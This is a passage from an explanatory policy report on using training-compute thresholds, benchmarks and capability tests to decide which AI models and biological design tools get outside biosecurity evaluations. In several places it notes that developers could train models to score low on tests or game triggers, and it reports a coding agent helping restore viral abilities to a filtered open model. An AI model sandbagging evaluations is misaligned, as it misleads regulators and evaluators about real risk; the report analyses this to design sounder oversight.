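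None of this reasoning involves a measurement of biological risk. Such a measurement would require testing models of many sizes to find the amount of compute at which they start to give an attacker real help. The early evidence would not have supported a line at 10^25. OpenAI's early trial found no significant benefit from GPT-4, a model above that line, though the trial was too small to prove that the line was too low. The AI Act also uses its line for several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, and there is no reason to expect them all to become serious at the same amount of compute.

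A regulator could fairly reply that nobody had the data to set a better threshold in 2023, and that a round number near the leading models was a sensible place to start looking. If the threshold was chosen that way, which side of 10^25 a model falls on is not evidence of whether it is dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept this weakness in their case for compute thresholds. Compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to abilities, and abilities to risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that it should be used to select which models get a closer look, and tests of the model itself to determine which protective measures its developer must take.

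They argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more easily reversed the duties attached to it should be. Other fields of regulation work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly EU users must assess the risks it creates. A platform of that size could affect a great many people if it were harmful, though its size alone doesn't show that it is.

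On this view, a compute threshold is a suitable trigger for an outside biological test, since a test is a form of scrutiny. Delaying release until the result arrives is a stronger measure, but Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. A delay that ends with the test would meet that condition, while a permanent ban on releasing models above a certain size would not. They also think stricter duties call for a higher threshold, so a law requiring a full outside test should probably set a higher one than a law requiring only a notice to the government.

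An alternative is to filter models directly by ability, for example by having every developer run a short biology test and sending the models that score high to outside evaluators. That would be closer to what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler object that nobody can run such a test until the model exists, that developers could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them, and that researchers don't agree on what a good test looks like. Results from OpenAI's o3 support the last point, since a legal trigger based on the easier virology format would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

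Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, has argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler concede much of the argument about risk, but say it overlooks the limited purpose of a first filter. Her argument that fixed thresholds go out of date is harder to answer.

If the threshold is too low, developers pay to test many harmless models, and those tests take up the time of the few specialists in biological risk. A threshold that is too high can let a dangerous model reach the public without any outside test, and this mistake is permanent if the model is open-weight. That permanence is a good reason to accept a fair number of unnecessary tests, provided evaluators can still do the important ones properly.

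The AI Act allows both kinds of mistake to be corrected. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, the developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the line and anything else that affects its abilities. The Commission can also classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. But to use that power on a biologically dangerous model, officials would first have to learn of the danger without the help of a required test.

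### How many models each line covers

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to counts by the research organisation Epoch AI that Kumar and Manning cite. Kumar and Manning also forecast the totals for the end of 2028.

| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
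| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started with the total compute used for AI and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They assigned 40% of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold. In 2023, about 90% of training compute had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

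The forecast may be too low because the underlying database lists only notable models and the forecast ignores models that other companies have modified. It may also be too high, because some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning also made the forecast in early 2025 from data that ended in 2023. It is better evidence for the direction of change than for any exact number. If the threshold stays fixed and training runs keep growing, more models will cross it each year than the year before.

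Those numbers are large for the people who would have to deal with them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 165 models were on sale in Europe, there would be four to five per staff member, and biology is only one of the risks the unit has to consider. Outside evaluators face a similar limit. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to a final report on GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a team working all year on one model at a time would finish about 20.

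### Moving the line

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In an October 2025 study that doesn't represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year.

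The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on press reports of an internal note. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. The AI Act amendments that took effect on 27 July left the existing duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

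Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, several times the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

One way around this is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule applying to every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A modest number of evaluators could test that many. Developers would find the rule harder to plan for, since a competitor's training run could move the threshold while their own was under way. Applying the rule would also require knowing the size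 of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

A relative line has a more serious flaw for biological risk, because the help an attacker needs doesn't increase when another company trains a larger model. Suppose that models first give dangerous help at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Once the largest run passed 3 × 10^27, a relative rule would stop requiring tests of new models trained with 3 × 10^26. More efficient training methods make this worse, because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute over time. A relative line works well for early warning of what the newest models can do, but if the purpose is to stop any dangerous model from being released untested, it will exempt more of them every year.

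Heim and Koessler offer a better reason for raising a line, namely evidence that the models just above it pose little risk. A regulator that raises the line only because its staff can't keep up gains no such evidence. For biology, the evidence would have to come from the outside tests. If evaluators had thoroughly tested a range of models between 10^25 and 10^26 and found no meaningful help for an attacker, a regulator could exempt similar models with some confidence, at least until training methods improved.

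## Where size stops tracking danger, and what other triggers are used

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold that covers the dangerous models this year may miss equally dangerous ones next year. It may also cover models that would be of little use to an attacker. Hooker (2024) argues this at length in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, part of a company that develops language models. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere For AI primer for policymakers, is based on her essay.

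### How small models catch up

Hooker's evidence comes largely from a public leaderboard of open models. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B. Over about two years, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2%. She credits cleaner training data, better fine-tuning and training on the outputs of larger models.

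These comparisons use parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are based on training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as an 80-billion-parameter one if it learns from ten times as much text, so some of the small models may have used more compute than their size suggests. The leaderboard also measured general ability, not biology. Still, the doubling among small models is hard to explain by longer training alone, and it supports her view that methods matter as well as scale.

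The effect on a fixed threshold is simple to calculate. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A new model trained with a tenth of the compute will then match an older one after

t = log 10 / log r

years. The table applies this to an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The rates are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements.

| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^25 model matches the older model | Compute needed to match it after two years |
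|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The realistic rate depends partly on which improvements one counts. Better training algorithms alone would give a lower rate than algorithms, cleaner data and imitation of larger models together. The highest rate is hard to believe as a lasting trend. At that rate, and at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, someone could match a model that cost $70 million two years earlier by spending about $20,000 on processors. A rate that holds for general language tests may also not hold for biology.

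Even at the lowest rate, if 10^26 FLOP were the right threshold today, new models would reach the same ability with a third of that compute a year later. The regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering them. But Kumar and Manning forecast growth in the number of covered models, which puts pressure on regulators to raise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours compute thresholds, proposes powers to revise them quickly, but these would help only if the regulator knew whether to raise or lower the threshold.

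A threshold could instead use "effective compute", which counts better training methods as additional compute. Heim and Koessler consider it a better indicator of risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. A regulator would have to choose a yearly rate like those in the table, and that choice would determine which models the law covered.

They also reply that the drift is gradual, and that a developer can't cut compute at will without weakening its model. That answers the worry about evasion, but a small model can be just as dangerous when nobody designed it to evade the rules.

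### Gains after the main training run

A developer can greatly improve a model after the expensive part of training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold at about a tenth of the level they would otherwise choose.

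They doubt that these techniques let small models overtake much larger ones, because the large models benefit too, sometimes more. This is reassuring for finding the most capable models but less so for biological risk, since an attacker needs a certain amount of help, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to fall below a compute threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, notes that a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the larger model it learned from. Its developer may still fall under the EU rules, since the AI Act also allows officials to judge a model's capabilities by indicators and benchmarks.

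Specialised fine-tuning takes even less compute, and often someone other than the original developer does it. Hooker notes that the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face are base models, which are best suited to further training. The company that pre-trains a model may never learn that a second company taught it to follow instructions and a third trained it on biology.

Users can also spend more computation when they run the model, by having it reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But according to the same paper, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation without substantial further research. The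 paper does show a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

In a more recent example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated attack on a company network in which models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and showed no sign of levelling off. How far this applies to biology is unclear, but it means that a test result is hard to interpret unless the testers report how much computation they allowed.

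A law could count this computation too, but the total would then depend on the user as well as the model, so nobody could calculate it before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold for training compute. This threshold would have to apply to a narrower group, such as models built to reason at length, because otherwise it would replace the higher one.

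A product can also become more dangerous without any change in the training compute of the models it uses. A model connected to a search engine can look up recent research that it didn't learn in training. Some models can take in whole books at once, and Hooker warns that a user could supply sensitive biological data this way. Developers also combine several models into one product, and each may fall below the threshold. A useful test therefore has to cover the product with its tools attached.

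### Large models that pose little danger

If a developer removed the most hazardous biology papers from its training data, as the MIT group recommended in 2023, the model would take almost the same amount of compute to train but might be much less useful to an attacker. A compute threshold would treat the two versions alike. Hooker points out that it would also treat two models with equal compute alike when only one has had safety training.

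Neither step would justify an automatic exemption. A user could supply the missing papers through a long prompt or a search tool, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on them. An outside test is the sensible way to find out whether the removal worked, so it would be useful even if the threshold had selected a harmless model.

Hooker is more concerned about thresholds covering models that are large for reasons unrelated to risk. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to perform well in each. A low threshold could burden developers who are trying to reach more people, with no gain in safety.

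Hooker's most damaging argument is that regulators can't reliably predict how much compute gives a model a dangerous ability. They would need to know this at least roughly to justify a particular threshold. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Hooker found that none of the policies she examined gave a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

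She would replace the fixed number with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combined compute with other measures, including specialised biology tests, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would give evaluators a predictable workload. But a dangerous model could escape scrutiny because enough higher-ranked ones came out that year, as could also happen with a threshold set relative to the largest training run. Because the cutoff is a percentage, a developer could also influence the ranking by releasing many weak models.

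### The SB 1047 veto

The same disagreement came up in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Newsom questioned whether the cost and computation of training should determine which models a law covers. The alternative he gave was to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that somebody has to decide which models to evaluate. Without a size threshold, every new model would need an expensive set of tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. It concedes that testing every model would catch some dangerous ones that a compute threshold misses, but says this would also require thousands of evaluations of models that predictably pose no risk. It proposes testing every model above the threshold and restricting only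 those with worrying results.

Heim and Koessler also treat compute as a first filter, as do *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Using compute this way answers Newsom's objection, although the objection would still apply to a law that banned models for their size alone.

Transformer's defence is that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, which have consistently been the most capable. The article acknowledges that this covers only part of the problem, and it sets aside what to do when smaller models later gain the same abilities.

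For biological risk, the value of testing a small model depends on which other models are available. Testing it achieves little if people can already download a large model with the same dangerous ability. But if the large models are all behind working safeguards, a small open-weight model could be the first to offer that ability without them, and testing it would matter more than testing another closed frontier model.

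### Comparing the triggers

A regulator could use criteria other than compute to decide which models need an outside test. These criteria differ mainly in when the information needed to apply them becomes available and in which dangerous models they miss.

| Trigger | What the regulator must know | When it can know | How a developer could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Choose a favourable way of counting | Efficient, distilled or specialised models |
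| Capability threshold | What the model enables people to do | After training and thorough testing | Test half-heartedly, or read vague wording generously | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Benchmark score | The model's score on a fixed test | Soon after training | Train the model to score low, or choose an easy format | Abilities outside the test |
| Training cost | What the developer spent | Before training, as a budget | Shift costs to a partner or another project | Cheap models, including distilled ones |
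| Developer's revenue | The company's accounts | Usually after the year ends | Put the model in a separate company | Start-ups and groups that give models away |
| Number of users | How many people use the model | After release | Split users among several products | Downloaded copies and little-used models |
| Official designation | Enough evidence to justify a decision | Whenever officials obtain it | Withhold information | Models that officials know little about |

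A capability threshold comes closest to what regulators care about, but it is circular as a trigger for testing. Suppose a law requires an outside test for any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Someone must first test a model for that ability to find out whether the law applies. If the developer runs this first test, the company with the most to gain from a low result decides whether outsiders test the model. If an outside body runs it, every model needs an outside test, which is the burden a trigger is meant to avoid.

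This circularity does little harm in a developer's own safety policy, because the company can test each major model anyway and use the threshold to decide which safeguards to apply. It matters much more in a law. Some versions of SB 1047, for example, would have covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. The clause would have let regulators pursue an efficient small model if they had some reason to suspect it.

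*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects to using capability tests as the main trigger because they cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. The objection is weaker for biological risk than for AI risk in general, since specialists know many of the steps at which an attacker would need help, but it still applies to unfamiliar methods of attack.

Benchmark scores are quicker to obtain, but a pass mark soon goes out of date. On SecureBio's virology test, human experts scored about 22%. According to figures compiled by Anterola and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about 30% and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, about 52%. A trigger set at the experts' score would have covered every model in those figures, so it would no longer help evaluators choose among leading models. It could still help with small or specialised models, where ability varies more. Keeping the questions secret makes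 it harder to train a model for the test, and a US order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark. However, a developer that suspects a test can still make its model worse at biology questions generally.

Training cost is known early, but the price of compute keeps falling. If $70 million buys 10^26 FLOP today and the price halves in about two years, the same run will then cost $35 million and drop below a $70 million threshold. Better algorithms reduce the cost further. Unless the regulator keeps lowering the threshold, it will exempt increasingly capable models each year. Revenue is an even worse guide to which models need testing because it measures the company, though it is a reasonable way to decide who can afford to pay for a test.

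The number of users is a sensible trigger for testing for harms that grow with the audience, such as biased answers, but biological misuse might need only one user. Heim and Koessler see a place for user numbers alongside compute, to catch the most widely used models. However, those numbers are generally available too late for a test before release. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody may know how many are running it.

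Official designation, which the EU Act already allows, lets a regulator consider all these factors. Officials could in principle designate a small model because its developer trained it heavily on biology, if they learned of that training in time. Developers would find it harder to predict whether the law covered them. Designation can catch models that a numerical trigger misses, but it would be a slow way to select models routinely.

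### How developers word their biological thresholds

Lawmakers who wanted to use a capability threshold would probably look first to developers' own policies for wording. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the policies of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds broad agreement that a model needs closer attention if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

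In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared the current wording at three companies.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | Actors with low to medium resources | "Novices" |
| Lower threshold: result | They create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Expected harm rises at a severe scale in set scenarios | They create known biological or chemical threats |
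| Upper threshold | Significant help for capable groups, such as expert-backed teams, in causing damage far beyond COVID-19 | None published | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the technical work without people |

The companies' lower thresholds describe similar people and similar help, so a common standard looks most feasible at that level. But they imply different tests. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which includes how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

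The upper thresholds differ more. Google DeepMind has none, and OpenAI's includes a model that works alone, which Anthropic's doesn't mention. Anterola and colleagues think methods need more work before there is a common upper standard.

The wording these policies share leaves a lot to each company's judgement. They count a model's help only if it is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody has defined how much help that means. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses its lower threshold, and it will probably revise the wording.

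Companies also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In the 2025 comparison, Anthropic used online resources from 2023, while Amazon used other publicly available research and tools. If each new model helps a beginner slightly more than the last, and the baseline includes last year's models, each increase may look too small to matter even though the total is large. A fixed baseline shows the total increase, but it also counts help that people can already get elsewhere, so blocking one model may do little good. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

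*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a company must decide before it can measure such a threshold. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, mostly from Amazon, defined a non-expert in biology as someone who had completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the field. They limited the study to planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and compared people using a model with people using ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team also separated help in writing a plan from scratch from help in improving an existing one. Changing any of these choices could change the result.

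Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum standard from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The chance that an attack with several steps succeeds is roughly the product of the chances of completing each step. A hypothetical attacker with an 80% chance of getting the planning right and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work has a 4% chance overall. Perfect advice on planning would raise that only to 5%, but help that doubled the chance in the laboratory would raise it to 8%. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where leading models already score well.

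Their proposed standard would therefore depend on how much a model helps with the practical steps, where the main obstacles remain. It might apply when a model doubled the estimated chance of success under fairly pessimistic assumptions. They could not turn this into a working threshold because nobody has published good enough estimates for those steps. They found no test that covers the whole process, that other groups have validated, and that leading models have not already mastered. Researchers also have almost no modern biological attacks to check their estimates against, unlike with hacking. If a legislature wrote a common biological threshold into law now, there would be no agreed way to measure whether a model had crossed it.

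### A size filter, a short test and a full evaluation

A staged system avoids most of the circularity. The regulator first uses training compute to pick out models that might be capable enough to be a concern. Each of these gets a short biology test, and only those that score well go on to a full outside evaluation. The short test can be rough because it only has to identify models worth evaluating fully, not establish whether they are dangerous.

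Suppose that 100 new models exceed the compute threshold in a year and that 10 of them would give an attacker serious help. The short test flags nine of those 10, so one dangerous model escapes full evaluation, and it wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. Evaluators then carry out 27 full evaluations. At 18 days each, the time SecureBio spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, one team would need about a year and four months, compared with almost five years to evaluate all 100.

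The regulator can reduce that last number by lowering the pass mark, though this produces more false alarms. That is usually worthwhile for open-weight models, because their release is permanent. The saving also makes a lower compute threshold affordable. A regulator worried about more efficient training could lower the threshold tenfold, use the short test to remove most of the additional models, and fully evaluate the rest.

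The short test can be expected to produce false alarms. In the Amazon study, models sometimes gave instructions that graders rated as expert-level, but the full comparison confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep early signals separate from confirmed findings. A law that treated a high score on the short test as proof of danger would hold back models that a full evaluation might clear.

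The short test should be hard to game because it determines which developers avoid the longer one. An outside body should choose the questions, keep them private, and run the test with the tools and computing power that a determined user could obtain. Developers could run the test on their own premises if outsiders could check the records. Refusals should not count as wrong answers, since a model can refuse a question that it could answer correctly.

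Small models would still go untested because they fall below the size threshold, however well the later tests worked. If officials had the power to designate models, they could send a small model to the short test on reasonable suspicion, for example because its developer had distilled it from a model that failed a full evaluation. They would need only enough evidence to justify a brief test, which is far easier to obtain than proof that the model is dangerous.

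## Models trained on biological data

A size filter works worst for biological AI models, which include the design tools that Sandbrink feared would raise the ceiling of harm.

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T, and proteins are chains of twenty kinds of amino acid. A model can learn the patterns in these sequences much as a chatbot learns the patterns in text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. RFdiffusion, from the laboratory of the chemist David Baker, designs proteins that don't exist in nature. Other models estimate how a mutation would affect a protein. These tools return a sequence, a shape or a score, without advice on laboratory work. Users have to know what to ask for, and then make the designs and test whether they work.

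### Why a threshold for chatbots misses them

The general compute thresholds rely on compute being a fairly good predictor of what a chatbot can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is, or will be, a good guide to the abilities of biological tools. Unlike a chatbot, which has to learn about a wide range of subjects, a biological tool may only need to do one job well. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) gives an example from ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks for models that predict the effects of mutations. GEMME, a model with only a handful of parameters, ranked tenth of the 72 models with results on one type of data. It beat some much larger protein models, and no plausible compute threshold would cover it.

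Biological models also differ in who develops them. Universities build many of the leading ones, whereas Heim and Koessler counted it as an advantage of compute thresholds that they spare most universities. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from had cost about $12 billion and taken decades of laboratory work to collect. If data is what limits these models, a compute threshold is based on the less expensive input.

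### The 10^23 line

The American order of 2023 set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, which was a thousandth of the general one. A developer whose model crossed it had to report to the government. Rivera explains that both thresholds used compute as an easily measured stand-in for risk. A lower threshold for biology fits that reasoning, since biological models are generally smaller than chatbots, but the reasoning doesn't show why the number should be 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24.

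Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, shows what the lower line could catch. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single DNA letter. The usual formula gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 22 times the biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold and about 1/45 of the American one. Without a separate biological threshold, the model's size would not have triggered any duty.

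The table adds three protein models. The figures for RFdiffusion and AlphaFold 3 come from Rivera, and the figure for AlphaFold 2 comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation.

| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Position relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | About 470 times below |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shape of proteins | 3 × 10^21 | About 33 times below |
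| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 times above |
| Evo 2 | Predicts and generates DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | About 22 times above |

Rivera argues that designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting the shape of existing ones. Yet the threshold would have caught AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, and missed RFdiffusion, which designs proteins. Lowering it to 10^20 would catch both, but it would also catch a lot of ordinary academic work and still miss models like GEMME. The developer of a model that learned largely from protein structures could also have argued that the rule didn't apply, because the order covered models trained mainly on biological *sequence* data.

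Growth in training compute would also have moved leading models closer to the threshold. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading biological models grows two- to fourfold a year. At that rate, leading models would go from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in roughly 20 to 40 months.

No equivalent threshold has replaced the one in the order President Trump revoked in January 2025. American policy has instead concentrated on laboratories and DNA suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two new policies. One, from July 2026, restricts research that would create or modify certain dangerous agents, including agents first designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as building a design model, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.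 The other, from November 2026, covers orders for synthetic DNA and places duties on suppliers and their customers, who aren't necessarily the people who develop design tools. Both policies apply mostly when someone tries to turn a design into a physical agent, and neither requires an outside test before a design tool is published.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2's developers chose to leave the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They wanted to share the model openly without helping anyone design viruses that harm people. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed potentially dangerous material from the training data for its open version.

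Rivera reports that filtering did little damage to the general performance of ESM3 or of the original Evo, an earlier model whose developers had also left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. The open version of ESM3 became much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses, which suggests that the filtering worked as intended. Filtering offers less protection once a model's parameters are public, because other people can train the model on the data its developers left out. Righetti and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities through further training, and Evo 2's developers have acknowledged this weakness.

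They then tested whether a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, makes this easier. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, used a commercial coding agent to repeat one of the two studies. It took her a weekend and cost less than $1,000. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused a request.

This was one person's attempt, with no comparison group. Lukosiute knew how to train models, and she could use published code that had not been available for the original study. The altered model clearly improved at predicting the viral sequences in its new training data, but its improvement on a small set of unseen sequences could have been due to chance. Predicting a sequence is also much less than designing a virus that works. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk, because other public models already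 do better on some tasks that would interest an attacker. The experiment is reasonable evidence that leaving out data slows people down, and that coding agents will shorten the delay.

An evaluator who tests only the released version of an open-weight biological model may therefore be testing the least dangerous version that anyone will use. A fuller test would include an attempt to restore the missing abilities.

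### Testing for named capabilities

In a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research organisation, Rivera concludes that compute is "a poor proxy for risk" and that policymakers should stop basing oversight on it, for chatbots as well as biological tools. He would use capability thresholds instead. Under his proposal, CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, would bring together developers, biologists and security specialists to work out how someone might cause harm with these tools and which abilities that would require. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have suggested examples of such abilities, including inferring from genetic data how transmissible a pathogen is and reliably generating the genomes of new viruses that can replicate.

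Once these thresholds existed, the Commerce Department could require companies whose models might have such abilities to submit those models to CAISI for testing before release. Federally funded projects would go through two reviews, one before the grant and one before the researchers released the model.

Pannu and colleagues also want evaluations to focus on a narrow list of capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm to the public. They would draw on scientists' long experience of recognising dual-use risks in laboratory research. Scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk, so such a list would not affect most developers.

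A list like this suits biological tools better than chatbots, because each tool does only a few things. A reader can often tell from a model's paper whether it generates genomes or only predicts protein shapes. It is much harder to establish how well the model does this and whether that would help an attacker. Developers often report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a model's ranking of mutations or designs with their ranking in laboratory experiments. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. But a model could score highly by correctly ranking industrial enzymes, and that score would not measure biological risk.

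Rivera proposes two better kinds of test. One would measure uplift, meaning how much a tool helps non-experts design hazardous molecules. The other would use sets of tasks based on hazardous molecules or safer stand-ins for them. He accepts that few such tests exist, and that a general set will be difficult to build because the tools' inputs and outputs differ so much.

His scheme also has the circularity of any capability threshold, since somebody has to suspect a model before CAISI tests it. The review before a grant partly avoids this, because a proposal describes a model's data and purpose before the model exists. That description is available earlier than a count of operations and is more informative. But the review would not cover privately funded models.

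### How RAND and its partner rate the tools

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes another way of deciding which tools to suspect. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched for AI tools used in biology across eight categories, ranging from protein engineering and genome design to predicting pathogens' properties and automating experiments. They found 1,131 tools, selected 57 of the most advanced, and gave each a single score for how readily someone could misuse it. The score combined the tool's abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity, and how easy it was to obtain.

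| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 red tools (more than 60%) are open source. Most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the research.

The criteria that Zakaria lists for the index include availability but not training compute. Considering availability is sensible for a misuse rating, because a dangerous tool that anyone can download is a bigger problem than the same tool on a company's private servers. But it makes the ratings harder to use before release, when nobody can download the tool yet. A regulator would have to rate the tool based on how its developers plan to release it.

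Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including computational tests, so a red rating is a reason to test a tool, not proof that it would help someone cause harm. Even among the most advanced tools, about half needed no immediate action, which supports Rivera's worry that blanket controls would burden useful research for little gain.

An index of AI biological tools soon becomes outdated because the field changes so quickly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that will eventually search the web for new tools automatically and refer the most worrying ones to experts. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the details. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, though it will not certify that they are safe.

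### When an agent runs the tool

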